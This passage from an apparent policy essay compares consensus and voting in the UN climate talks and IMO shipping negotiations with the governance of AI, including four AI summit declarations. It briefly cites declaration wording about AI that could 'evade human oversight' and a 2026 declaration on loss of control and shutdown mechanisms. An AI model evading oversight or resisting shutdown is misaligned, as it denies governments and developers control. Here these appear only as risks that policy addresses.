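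The study's evidence is qualitative, with no count of how often chairs ruled each way. The seven COPs it names do not include Cancún or Doha, its two most important cases, so it relies on published accounts for those. Its main finding also seems to conflict with The Global Observatory's claim that serious objections from one or two Parties rarely prevent adoption. The two sources are probably describing different settings. A facilitator in a side meeting loses little by giving way to an objection, but a president who does so in the closing plenary may lose the result of two years' work.

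As a remedy, Rietig and colleagues propose that chairs openly ask objectors to stand aside. The chair would first ask whether the other Parties have heard and considered the objector's concerns, and let the objector say what they have missed. The chair would then ask whether the objector could state its disagreement for the record and let the decision pass. If the objector refused, the chair could ask whether the objection was serious enough to stop everyone else. A Party should maintain a formal objection only if the decision would endanger the purpose of the convention or the integrity of the process.

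Asking is easy, and it would help a government that needs to show voters that it resisted. But the test for a formal objection is less useful than it looks. Bolivia opposed the Cancún Agreements because it thought they would fail to limit climate change, which is clearly an objection about the convention's purpose. Under the proposed test, Bolivia could have kept its veto in the case that supporters of chair discretion most admire. A state determined to block agreement can also answer every question and still refuse, and Rietig and colleagues concede that no interpretation of the rules can stop it.

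### The argument for the chair's discretion

*Climate of Consensus*, an article on managing decisions in the climate talks, recommends recognising the presidency's strategic leadership and making its best practices permanent. A case for letting chairs overrule objectors can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An isolated objection should not bind everyone else.
2. A chair can tell an isolated objection from a real division.
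3. The state that the chair overrules will tolerate the decision and go on cooperating.
4. A chair may therefore declare consensus over an isolated objection.

Espinosa defended the principle that isolated objections should not bind everyone when she told the Cancún plenary, "Consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto". Few people would let one government out of nearly 200 cancel years of work for a minor reason. But a state may be alone in objecting because the decision would burden only that state, and its case for a veto is strongest then. Bolivia was not in that position, since it objected that the agreements demanded too little.

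Even if the principle is right, a chair should not necessarily be the one to apply it. In Doha, al-Attiyah could have called a vote, because the Kyoto Protocol, like the convention, lets a three-fourths majority adopt amendments. Instead, he gavelled the decision through and said afterwards that he had adopted a majority decision. A vote would have broken the habit of never voting, but it would have shown how many states disagreed, and Russia could not have complained that the chair had invented the majority.

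Whether a chair can tell that an objector is isolated depends on the conference. Espinosa faced one objector, who had spoken openly, and the hall cheered her ruling. The situation was also clear in Doha, where Christiana Figueres, then head of the secretariat, said that every country had heard Russia's objection clearly. In Belém, however, the president gavelled the decision through despite a real division. The EU's 27 members and the five Latin American countries that complained about the indicators add up to 32, as many as rejected the Antalya Pact a year later. Not all 32 in Belém wanted to block the decision, and Panama said it would not hold up adoption.

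The chair is also a poor judge of whether consensus exists, because the president of a COP almost always represents the host country, which gains prestige from a successful outcome. The rules require impartiality, but a president who has spent a year preparing an agreement has an incentive to see an objection as isolated. The president also decides how long to look for raised nameplates before declaring consensus.

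The evidence is mixed on whether countries tolerate being overruled. Bolivia protested bitterly after Cancún, but the agreements survived and the talks continued. Russia retaliated at the Bonn meetings in June 2013, where a dispute over an agenda item it had proposed with Belarus and Ukraine kept the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, one of the two permanent bodies that prepare the COP's decisions, from agreeing on an agenda. The body lost the whole two-week session. The Moscow Times (2013) quoted the Russian delegate Oleg Shamanov as saying, "Our process is very sick." ECO, a newsletter that environmental groups publish at the talks, agreed that clear rules would be welcome but doubted that the three countries were sincere.

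The damage was limited. The Doha amendment stood, the other strands of the Bonn talks went ahead, and two and a half years later the Parties adopted the Paris Agreement. Supporters of chair discretion can fairly say that a second round of Kyoto targets justified losing one session, but not that an overruled state will accept its defeat. The Better Climate Governance (2021) policy brief on standing aside lists later obstruction, a weaker sense of ownership of the agreement and less faith in the process among the harms of ignoring an objector. The harm grew at Belém, where a negotiating group of Latin American countries that includes Panama and Colombia insisted in the closing session that presidents must not gavel items through without agreement again.

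### Whether a chair would overrule a great power

Chairs have openly overruled Bolivia and passed over Nicaragua, neither of which could do much about it, but have treated stronger objectors more carefully. In Katowice in 2018, Depledge recounts, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, which blocked the text. In Glasgow in 2021, China, India and South Africa objected at the last minute to a "phaseout" of coal. Delegates gathered on the plenary floor and changed the wording to "phase down", which angered Switzerland and others. Depledge's history of the talks contains no case of a chair gavelling through a decision over an open objection from the United States or China.

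A country's power does not fully explain whether chairs overrule its objection. Six countries with little power stopped the Copenhagen Accord, which both the United States and China wanted. Al-Attiyah ignored Russia, which is a great power by most definitions. India is not weak either, and its objection in Baku made no difference.

But the decisions in Doha and Baku could work without the state that objected. Russia had declined to take on a target for the second Kyoto period, so the amendment did not depend on Russia cutting its emissions. The Baku goal relies mainly on developed countries for money, so India's objection did not reduce what they had promised. By contrast, a coal phaseout without China and India would have left out the two largest users of coal. Katowice fits this explanation less well, because "welcoming" a report would have required nothing of the three objectors. The chair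 there faced three powerful states at once, over a text that mattered mostly as a signal.

These cases are few and probably understate the influence of great powers, because drafters can remove what the United States or China objects to before a text reaches the plenary.

This is the most awkward part of the climate record for AI governance. The United States and China host the leading developers, so they are the most likely to object to strict rules on testing or reporting, and the rules would achieve little without them. In the example of the ten states negotiating over AI accident reports, the objecting state is home to a large developer. If the chair gavels the proposal through, the other nine will have a decision but no reports from that developer. The objecting government may also cut off access to its experts and testing facilities, a more serious retaliation than the loss of two weeks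 of talks in Bonn. The decision might still put pressure on the developer, particularly if it sells its products in the other nine countries and they write the reporting duty into their own laws. But the pressure would then come mostly from those laws rather than from the chair's ruling.

Chairs of an AI body could more safely declare consensus over an objection when the decision does not need the objector's help, such as commissioning a scientific assessment, publishing voluntary guidance or adopting an agenda. Other members could go ahead with these even if a great power objected, provided that they did not depend on its money. At AI summits, where the host also controls the text, a government that objects can decline to endorse it, so the host has less reason to overrule anyone.

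A chair would find it easiest to overrule a small state that objected to something the United States and China had agreed on. Overruling it would sometimes be right, as when a single government holds up a reporting system that every other member wants. But a small state might also be objecting to a duty that the two powers had designed for others and could easily meet themselves. If chairs overruled small states but never either power, small states would in practice lose the veto that the two powers kept.

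## Would a voting rule have produced stronger action?

A voting rule would take some power away from chairs, because it fixes in advance how many objectors can stop a decision. Many critics of the climate talks think it would also lead to stronger action. Mads Christensen, the head of Greenpeace International, wrote in 2025 that the lack of voting was "at the heart" of the talks' paralysis, according to the environmental magazine Grist. At the start of COP31, Goodfellow notes, the climate scientist Johan Rockström called in *Nature* for majority voting as "a top priority". The reformers' argument depends on four claims about the climate talks, and anyone who applies it to AI needs a fifth:

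1. A large enough majority of Parties wanted stronger decisions than consensus allowed.
2. Those Parties would have voted for them.
3. The vote would have had legal or political force.
4. The outvoted states would have stayed in the treaty and complied.
5. AI resembles climate change in the respects that matter.

### The size of the majority

The convention has 198 Parties. If all of them voted, a simple majority would take 100 votes and a two-thirds majority 132. The largest documented group in favour of stronger wording on fossil fuels had 82 countries, 18 short of a simple majority and 50 short of two-thirds. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that these countries condemned the first draft of the main political text at COP30 in Belém because they wanted a firmer call for a roadmap away from fossil fuels.

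It is unclear how many countries opposed the roadmap. Ana Toni, the chief executive of COP30, said that a "great majority" of the country groups the presidency had consulted saw it as a red line. The presidency never published a list, and the number of groups opposed is a poor guide to how many countries would have voted against the roadmap, since groups differ in size and their members often disagree. Nobody objected when the president put the final text, without the roadmap, to the plenary, so none of the 82 was willing to block the package over the omission.

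A higher figure, of 130 supporters, circulated at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung, citing unnamed sources, attribute it to the EU and reply that the roadmap did not have the support of the Arab Group, the African Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the South American bloc Grupo Sur, and some of the island states and least developed countries. They count more than 100 countries in total. The two figures cannot both be right, because more than 30 countries would have to be on both sides. Their list is also doubtful because it includes Grupo Sur, to which Brazil belongs, and the roadmap was Brazil's own. Even 130 supporters would have been two votes short of two-thirds if every Party had voted.

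A smaller count is easier to check. On 20 November, ministers and envoys from 23 countries held a press conference to demand that the phrase "transitioning away from fossil fuels" go back into the text, and Carbon Brief's *23 countries call for COP31 cover text* (2026) names all of them. Eleven were EU members, and the EU later rejected the text as a bloc, so adding its other 16 members brings the total to 39. Support was surely wider, because most governments do not attend press conferences, but nothing on the public record from COP31 shows support from close to 100 countries.

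Abstentions could have made up some of the difference, because under draft Rule 42 every Party that abstains or leaves lowers the number of votes needed.

| Parties voting for or against | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-fourths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 100 | 132 | 149 |
| 160 | 81 | 107 | 120 |
| 132 | 67 | 88 | 99 |
| 123 | 62 | 82 | 93 |

The 82 countries of Belém could have won a two-thirds majority on their own only if at least 75 of the other 116 Parties had abstained or been absent, leaving no more than 41 to vote against them. A simple majority would have required only 35 abstentions or absences, which is plausible when an issue splits negotiating groups and many governments would rather not choose. Chatterjee and Kung report that on the last weekend in Antalya, many delegations were already leaving and the organisers feared that too few would remain to take decisions. A close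 vote held then might have depended on which delegations could afford to change their flights, and that would not have favoured small states.

A vote for "stronger action" would need a majority behind one particular text. *The Pacific COP that wasn’t* (Goodfellow, 2026) points out that the Marshall Islands objected to more than the missing words on fossil fuels. Its delegation also thought the draft's approach to overshooting the 1.5°C limit would favour oil and gas, and it complained that its partners had come with "empty hands". The fossil-fuel wording and larger payments each had some supporters who opposed the other.

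On finance, a two-thirds voting rule would instead favour developing countries. Their main bloc, the Group of 77 and China, has 134 members, two more than a two-thirds majority of the Parties requires. At COP30 the least developed countries proposed tripling adaptation finance to $120 billion a year by 2030. Carbon Brief lists the island states, the African Group and Grupo Sur among the supporters, and the EU among the opponents. If the Group of 77 had voted together under such a rule, it could have adopted that goal over the objections of every donor. Its members might not have done so, since they split over the adaptation indicators at the same conference. Still, a voting rule would more probably have produced a higher finance target than a fossil-fuel phase-out. Rich countries foresaw this in 1995, when they insisted on a veto over finance decisions.

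Reformers can fairly reply that under consensus, recruiting a hundredth supporter is pointless because one objector can still stop the text. Under a voting rule, the 82 supporters would have had a reason to look for 18 more, and undecided governments would have had a reason to bargain with them. So the counts don't disprove the first claim for fossil fuels, though it remains unproven.

### What happened when shipping put it to a vote

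The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, offers the best test of whether declared supporters vote as expected. It prefers consensus but can vote, and it has spent the past two years on a measure that oil producers oppose. That measure, the net-zero framework, would limit the emissions intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund used partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

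In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Supporters had 80% of the votes cast, well above two-thirds, but made up only about a third of the IMO's 176 members. Several Pacific island states abstained because they found the framework too weak and had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

Formal adoption, which needed a two-thirds majority, was due in October. Days before the meeting, the US government publicly threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

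Some of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn may not have opposed the framework. But if delegations had split the same way over adoption, the framework would have received 46% of the votes. American pressure probably explains much of the change, although nobody knows how many governments were swayed by the threats and how many had their own doubts about costs.

The opponents also used the rules to their advantage. Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the votes, but postponing it required only a simple majority. Both versions of Rule 42 in the climate convention's draft rules likewise let a simple majority decide matters of procedure, so a two-thirds rule for substance would have given both the reformers and the oil producers a new tool.

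The framework emerged "largely intact" from another attempt to weaken it at talks in early September 2026, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members still backed it three months later, including the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states. But the IMO never held the vote. The committee instead agreed on the outline of a weaker package as the basis for further talks in April 2027. The outline replaces the two tiers of emission limits with a single curve that would split in two at an unspecified date. It also lets shipping companies comply by investing in clean projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq.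 The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said there was no vote because members wanted a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make the later work harder, because the same states would have to write the guidelines and set up verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tom Pickerell of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, saw more danger in the search for agreement. He warned that countries might trade away "the ambition of an agreement they reached just last year" (World Resources Institute, 2026, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*).

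The supporters may have lacked two-thirds by then, or they may have had the votes and chosen not to use them, either for Dominguez's reasons or because they feared American retaliation. Either explanation weakens the second claim. Support can also change for reasons unrelated to procedure. Colombia helped found a coalition for moving away from fossil fuels but had withdrawn by COP31, as PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports.

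The voting rule did make a difference, though. It turned a proposal that consensus would have blocked into an approved draft, and states still judge the weaker draft against it. It also made obstruction harder. In a consensus body, Saudi Arabia could have stopped the framework by raising its nameplate. At the IMO, the opponents needed 57 votes and a campaign of threats, which they could manage because the United States was on their side.

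### What force a vote would have had

The shipping framework was worth threatening other countries over because adoption would normally make it law. An amendment of this kind to the IMO's pollution treaty takes effect automatically unless either a third of the treaty's Parties or Parties whose fleets make up half the world's merchant tonnage object within a set period. A government can opt out, but its ships must still meet the rules when they enter the ports of countries that accept them, so the framework would have affected outvoted states too.

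Most decisions of the climate conferences do not bind governments. The Dubai agreement of 2023 "calls on" Parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, each in its own way, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. Even if Parties had adopted stronger wording by 140 votes to 58, Saudi Arabia could have kept pumping as much oil as before. An amendment to the convention would bind only the governments that ratified it. Similarly, the Group of 77 could vote through a finance goal of $120 billion, but the parliaments of the donor countries would still decide whether to pay.

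A vote could have changed the political signal. The experts Grist interviewed were reluctant to guess how past conferences would have gone with voting, but the magazine suggests that a text might have called for a fossil-fuel "phaseout" instead of a "phase-down". Investors and courts pay attention to such words. They would also notice who had voted against them, and investors could infer less about future demand from a phaseout that the main coal and oil producers had rejected than from one they had accepted. But a recorded vote would make obstruction visible, because governments that now get wording removed in private would have to oppose it by name.

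A voting rule can also affect the outcome when no vote is held. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works elsewhere only "because there is a threat of a vote". Grist's examples are the Basel Convention and the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, whose Parties can vote but rarely do. In the earlier model of five states, if four can outvote the most reluctant one and adopt 8, that state is better off agreeing to 5. The other four may also prefer 5 with its cooperation to 8 without it, in which case all five adopt 5 by consensus.

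That requires the reluctant state to believe that the others would vote, which would be hard at first because the climate talks habitually avoid voting. Even at the IMO, whose members had voted on this framework twice, opponents could see by December 2026 that the leadership did not want a third vote.

This is the best argument for a voting rule in the climate talks, but the gains would be modest. Depledge, who supports voting by a large majority or by separate majorities of developed and developing countries, told Grist that the lack of voting "is not the number one reason" for the talks' disappointing results. That seems right. Better wording would have helped a little, but most of the obstacles to cutting emissions lie in national politics.

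### Whether outvoted states would have stayed

Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps everyone in the treaty. A state that loses an important vote may leave, and the states with the most oil, gas and coal are the most likely to do so. Negotiators would then have to choose between a strong decision among fewer states and a weak one among all of them.

Consensus has not kept every country in the climate agreements. The United States signed but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which the Parties had adopted by consensus. Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in November 2020 and again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump's government gave notice. On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the climate convention. That withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so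 the United States could not leave before January 2027.

The United States had never been outvoted in the climate talks, because the talks held no votes. Both of its departures followed changes of government at home, and no plausible decision rule would have prevented them. The departures did not make agreement noticeably easier. By COP31 the United States no longer had a veto over decisions under the Paris Agreement, but the Antalya Pact still failed.

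Voting rules also don't seem to keep states from joining a treaty. The ozone treaty allows votes and has as many Parties as the climate convention. But its members seldom vote, so their continued membership is weak evidence of how states react to being outvoted.

Whaling provides better evidence. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and still hunts whales. Japan stayed for decades, then left in 2019, the year after the commission voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to resume commercial whaling. It now hunts in its own waters and has stopped hunting in the Antarctic. So a determined state that keeps losing votes may well leave, as defenders of consensus fear. But the 1982 vote ended most commercial whaling, and Japan's departure did not undo that.

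Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how much the remaining states can achieve on their own. Erika Lennon, another lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that the risk could be worth taking because oil producers were not negotiating in good faith anyway. To see the trade-off in the five-state model, suppose that all five states are the same size and that each state still in the agreement acts at the agreed level.

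| Decision | Sum of the five states' levels | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus at 2, all five comply | 10 | 2 |
| Four-of-five vote for 8, all five comply | 40 | 8 |
| Four-of-five vote for 8, the outvoted state leaves | 32 | 0 |

If total action matters, the vote is better even when the outvoted state leaves, unless that state is very large. If it produces a share *w* of all emissions, the average level of action after the vote is 8 × (1 − *w*), against 2 under consensus, so the vote is worse only if *w* is above 75%. China, the largest emitter, produces about 30% of the world's greenhouse gases. This calculation overstates the benefit of voting in one respect, because factories may move to the state that has left and other members may become discouraged. But for climate change, strong action by most countries is generally worth more than weak action by all.

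If the lowest level matters, the ranking reverses. Consensus gives 2, and a vote that drives one state out gives 0.

### Where AI differs from climate change

The benefit of emission cuts depends on countries' total effort, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so every cut helps. Eradicating a disease, by contrast, depends on the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from a single country that fails to vaccinate.

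AI governance includes problems of both kinds. Each state's reports of AI accidents add to what the others know, so if nine of ten states share them, those nine still benefit even if the tenth has left. Preventing the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to disease eradication, because one careless developer can undo everyone else's precautions. One capable country can also do some work for everyone, such as inventing and publishing a better test for dangerous abilities.

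Consensus is not always the better rule for AI negotiators, even where the least careful actor determines the result. Suppose that safety tests prevent a disaster only if every state applies them at level 5 or above. A universal rule at level 2 would then fail just as surely as a strict rule that one developer's home state has rejected. Consensus has the advantage only where a little care by every state does some good. In other cases, states need the reluctant government's real agreement, which neither consensus nor voting can produce.

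An AI treaty would also have fewer indispensable members than a climate treaty. China, the United States, India, the EU and Russia produce roughly 60% of greenhouse gas emissions, and the rest comes from nearly every country on earth. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, most of them American and the others mainly Chinese. Washington and Beijing could settle a great deal between them, which would be easier than negotiating among 198 Parties. But if the United States left an AI treaty after losing a vote, the share *w* could well be above the 75% at which voting stops being worthwhile, even for problems that depend on total effort.

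Private firms play a part in both climate and AI governance. Oil companies lobby and sue, and negotiating states own several of the largest. AI companies also hold most of the information. They are the first to know what a new model can do and what has gone wrong in their laboratories, and governments often learn it from them. It helps that there are few AI companies, because a government can supervise five developers much more closely than millions of drivers, farmers and factories.

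Climate diplomacy is also slow, even relative to climate change. The IMO set its net-zero target in 2023, and its rules will take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Because the climate changes over decades, a six-year wait does harm but does not make the rules obsolete. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a technical limit that took six years to agree would apply to systems nobody used any more. This strengthens the case for voting on matters that need frequent updating, such as testing methods. Voting is not always quick, however, and the IMO vote meant to settle the shipping rules led to more than a year of delay.

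The difficulty of verification, however, is a reason to favour consensus for AI. Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from how much coal, oil and gas it burns, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. Observers can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and someone can copy a trained model onto a few drives. An outvoted state could formally stay in an AI treaty and quietly ignore the decision. Other members would find that harder to detect than a rise in coal use, so the willing cooperation that consensus is supposed to secure matters more for AI than for climate.

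Published arguments for the climate analogy mostly concern science. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They wanted an independent, expert-led body to tell governments what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Governments could reasonably borrow this idea without copying the COP. But the IPCC also has a consensus problem, because governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

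Hadrien Pouget and colleagues argue against simply copying the UN's climate process for AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They doubt that one institution could combine speed and scientific independence with the political support that a UN process brings, and they suggest dividing the work between a UN-led assessment and an independent one. Their objection concerns expert reports, but it applies more strongly to binding decisions, because governments have more at stake in the wording.

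### The climate lessons that survive

The lesson about pressure applies best to AI. Within six months, the United States helped turn an 80% majority for the shipping framework into a majority for delay, even though the framework mattered only moderately to it. It would have more reason to apply pressure over rules for its leading AI companies, and more means, since other countries depend on those companies' models and on American chip designs. China could also pressure its own trading partners. Supporters of a strict AI rule should therefore not assume that every sympathetic government will vote for it, especially when the vote is months away.

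The climate record also weakens the usual argument for giving every state a veto, which is that it keeps powerful states in the treaty. Consensus did not stop the United States from leaving the Paris Agreement, so negotiators who weaken an AI treaty to keep a powerful state in may see it leave anyway. They would do better to ask what that state gains from membership, such as other countries' accident reports or access to their markets, because those gains give it a reason to stay after losing a vote.

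The reformers' view that strong action by most states is better than weak action by all applies only to some AI tasks. It holds for work that most states can usefully do without the rest, including accident reporting, shared research and common testing methods. A majority can also vote for limits on the most dangerous systems, but those limits will not work unless the majority includes the governments of the leading developers.

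## AI summit declarations and the freedom not to sign

A government that dislikes the final text of an AI summit declaration can decline to sign it, but unlike an objection in the climate talks, its refusal doesn't stop the others from issuing the text. The declaration is non-binding and applies only to the governments that endorse it. In the example of the ten states, nine would publish their promise to report serious AI accidents without the tenth.

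A government that never replies to a summit declaration is left off the list of signatories, whereas under consensus its silence would help to adopt the text. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 had participants from more than 100 countries, and 57 countries signed its statement. Some of the other countries may have sent only researchers or companies, but some governments probably never made up their minds.

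A holdout loses its veto but keeps some leverage, because the host may weaken the text to win its signature, depending on what that signature is worth. In the earlier model of five states, suppose that each state signs any text it would have accepted under consensus, and that the host values a declaration at its level times the total worth of its signatures. If four states' signatures are worth 1 each, a text at level 8 that wins those four is worth 32 to the host. A text at level 2 also wins the most reluctant state, whose signature is worth *v*, so the text is worth 2 × (4 + *v*). The host gains by weakening the text only if *v* is above 12. Under consensus, the reluctant state could hold the group at level 2 even if its signature were worth nothing to the host.

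An American signature could well matter as much as a dozen others on a declaration about testing the most capable models, since most of the companies that build them are American. It would matter much less on a declaration about teaching AI skills in schools.

### Four declarations

The series of AI summit declarations began in November 2023 with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit produced the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The AI Action Summit in Paris then produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the New Delhi declaration and the list of its endorsers.

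| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing, besides the EU | 29 | 27 | 57 | 90 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Host in charge of the text | United Kingdom | South Korea and the United Kingdom | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Strongest wording on safety | "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including AI that could "evade human oversight" | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "Advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" |

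The Bletchley figure includes New Zealand, which joined almost a year late. The Seoul summit produced several texts, and the table covers the one that ministers agreed to. Only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration from the day before, which had an annex on safety science (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The ministers' text also covered AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024).

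The Paris list has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, which probably explains the count of 58 in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives the French presidency's figure of 61, more than the list contains. Fifteen organisations also signed, among them the UN, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

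### How the host controls the text

The host writes the declaration and decides when it is finished, although other governments can comment on drafts. For the Paris summit, the EU's papers are the best record of this process. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the European Commission presented drafts to member governments on 14, 21 and 31 January, and a final version reflecting their comments on 4 February. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member governments had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, after two deadline extensions. The summit opened four days later.

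India worked to a similar timetable. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists an EU paper of 15 January, in which the Commission was still preparing to discuss a New Delhi declaration. By 10 February, EU member governments had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). India issued that text 11 days later with only small language corrections.

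The leaders at the Paris and New Delhi summits had almost nothing left to negotiate. In Antalya, by contrast, the presidency was still redrafting its pact at 2 a.m. on 22 November. An early deadline limits a holdout's influence. After 6 February 2025, a large concession would have required France to go back to the 27 EU governments that had just approved the text. A climate president who writes a text still needs nearly 200 Parties not to object, whereas an AI summit host needs only the signatures it wants.

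A drawback of the freedom not to sign is that it gives hosts a reason to leave out of the declaration whatever might put a government off. Hosts want their summit to look successful, and the number of signatures is the easiest measure of success to advertise.

### Paris and New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration in Paris, and neither explained why at first, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The British government later said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little in it about national security and too little practical clarity on global governance. The US government gave less detail, though Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. AL24 News summarises the two countries' reasons as national interests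 and regulation.

Britain said it did not sign because it wanted a firmer text on security, while the United States said it wanted less international regulation. The EU and Saudi Arabia were similarly far apart in Antalya, and the pact failed there. In Paris, France lost two important signatures but still issued the statement, which China signed. Under consensus, France would have had to find wording that both Britain and the United States accepted, or end the summit without a statement.

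A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The two positions are compatible, because the New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance". In Paris, signatories had listed "coordination in international governance" among their priorities and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. In New Delhi, signatories promised to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The United States also had reason to be on good terms with the host, because India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with technology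 supply chains, during the summit (Daily Observer, *India signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Endorsing such a text had almost no downside for the United States and little for Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, which are all on the list.

### Why the New Delhi counts differ

News reports give at least four figures for the number of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, each correct for a particular date or way of counting. On 21 February 2026 the declaration had 88 endorsers. Agence France-Presse, in Daily Sabah (2026), broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations (the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total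 to 91.

They joined at different times. A copy of the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but neither of the other two. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives "89 countries and the EU", which matches the total of 91 with the UN agency left out. Colombia joined after that. The ministry's list now has 92 endorsers, 90 of them countries, so 90 is the number to compare with the 57 in Paris.

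### Whether hosts weakened the texts to win signatures

The declarations became much milder as more governments signed. The Bletchley text uses "risk" or "risks" well over a dozen times, and the Paris text only once, about information integrity. The New Delhi text does not contain "risk", "harm" or "safety". A natural explanation is that hosts gave up strong wording to attract the governments whose signatures mattered most, as drafters in the climate talks do to win over a holdout.

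The order of events does not fit this well. The United States and China both signed the text that warned of catastrophe. In May 2024 the United States also signed the Seoul statement, which referred to "severe risks", but less than nine months later it refused to sign the much milder one in Paris. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. His administration objected more to regulation and international governance than to warnings about dangerous AI, so softer language on safety did not give it what it wanted.

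France also made no serious late attempt to win it over. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the text as it stood on 7 February. The final version repeats its paragraph on trust and safety word for word. The main change replaced a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with a vaguer one taking note of discussions in international forums. Someone may have asked for that change, but it did not secure either of the missing signatures.

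The New Delhi declaration fits the explanation better. It dropped international governance, and the United States signed it. But the wording was in place by 10 February, so any concession to Washington came earlier. India also had its own reasons to want a text about access and growth, since it has a large technology industry and many poor citizens but none of the leading AI developers. Only one of the declaration's seven themes concerns security. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, where safety had already shrunk to a short paragraph.

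Wider participation may also have changed the text. Forty countries on the New Delhi list had not signed in Paris, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, whose governments may have welcomed the removal of the Paris text's references to human rights. But wider participation does not explain the loss of the warnings about safety, because Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley text, which contained such warnings.

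The hosts' priorities probably explain most of the decline in safety wording. There is a stronger case that the missing references to governance were a concession to the United States, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the omission would also have suited several other governments.

A declaration from outside the summit series offers a better test, because the host was again France. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed what the French presidency calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists the signatories. The declaration covers loss of control over AI systems, the publication of test results in a standard format, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and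 internal use. The text goes much further than any of the four summit declarations.

The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, India and Germany did not. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. Britain's signature makes its 2025 explanation more believable, since it signed a firmer text that the United States had not.

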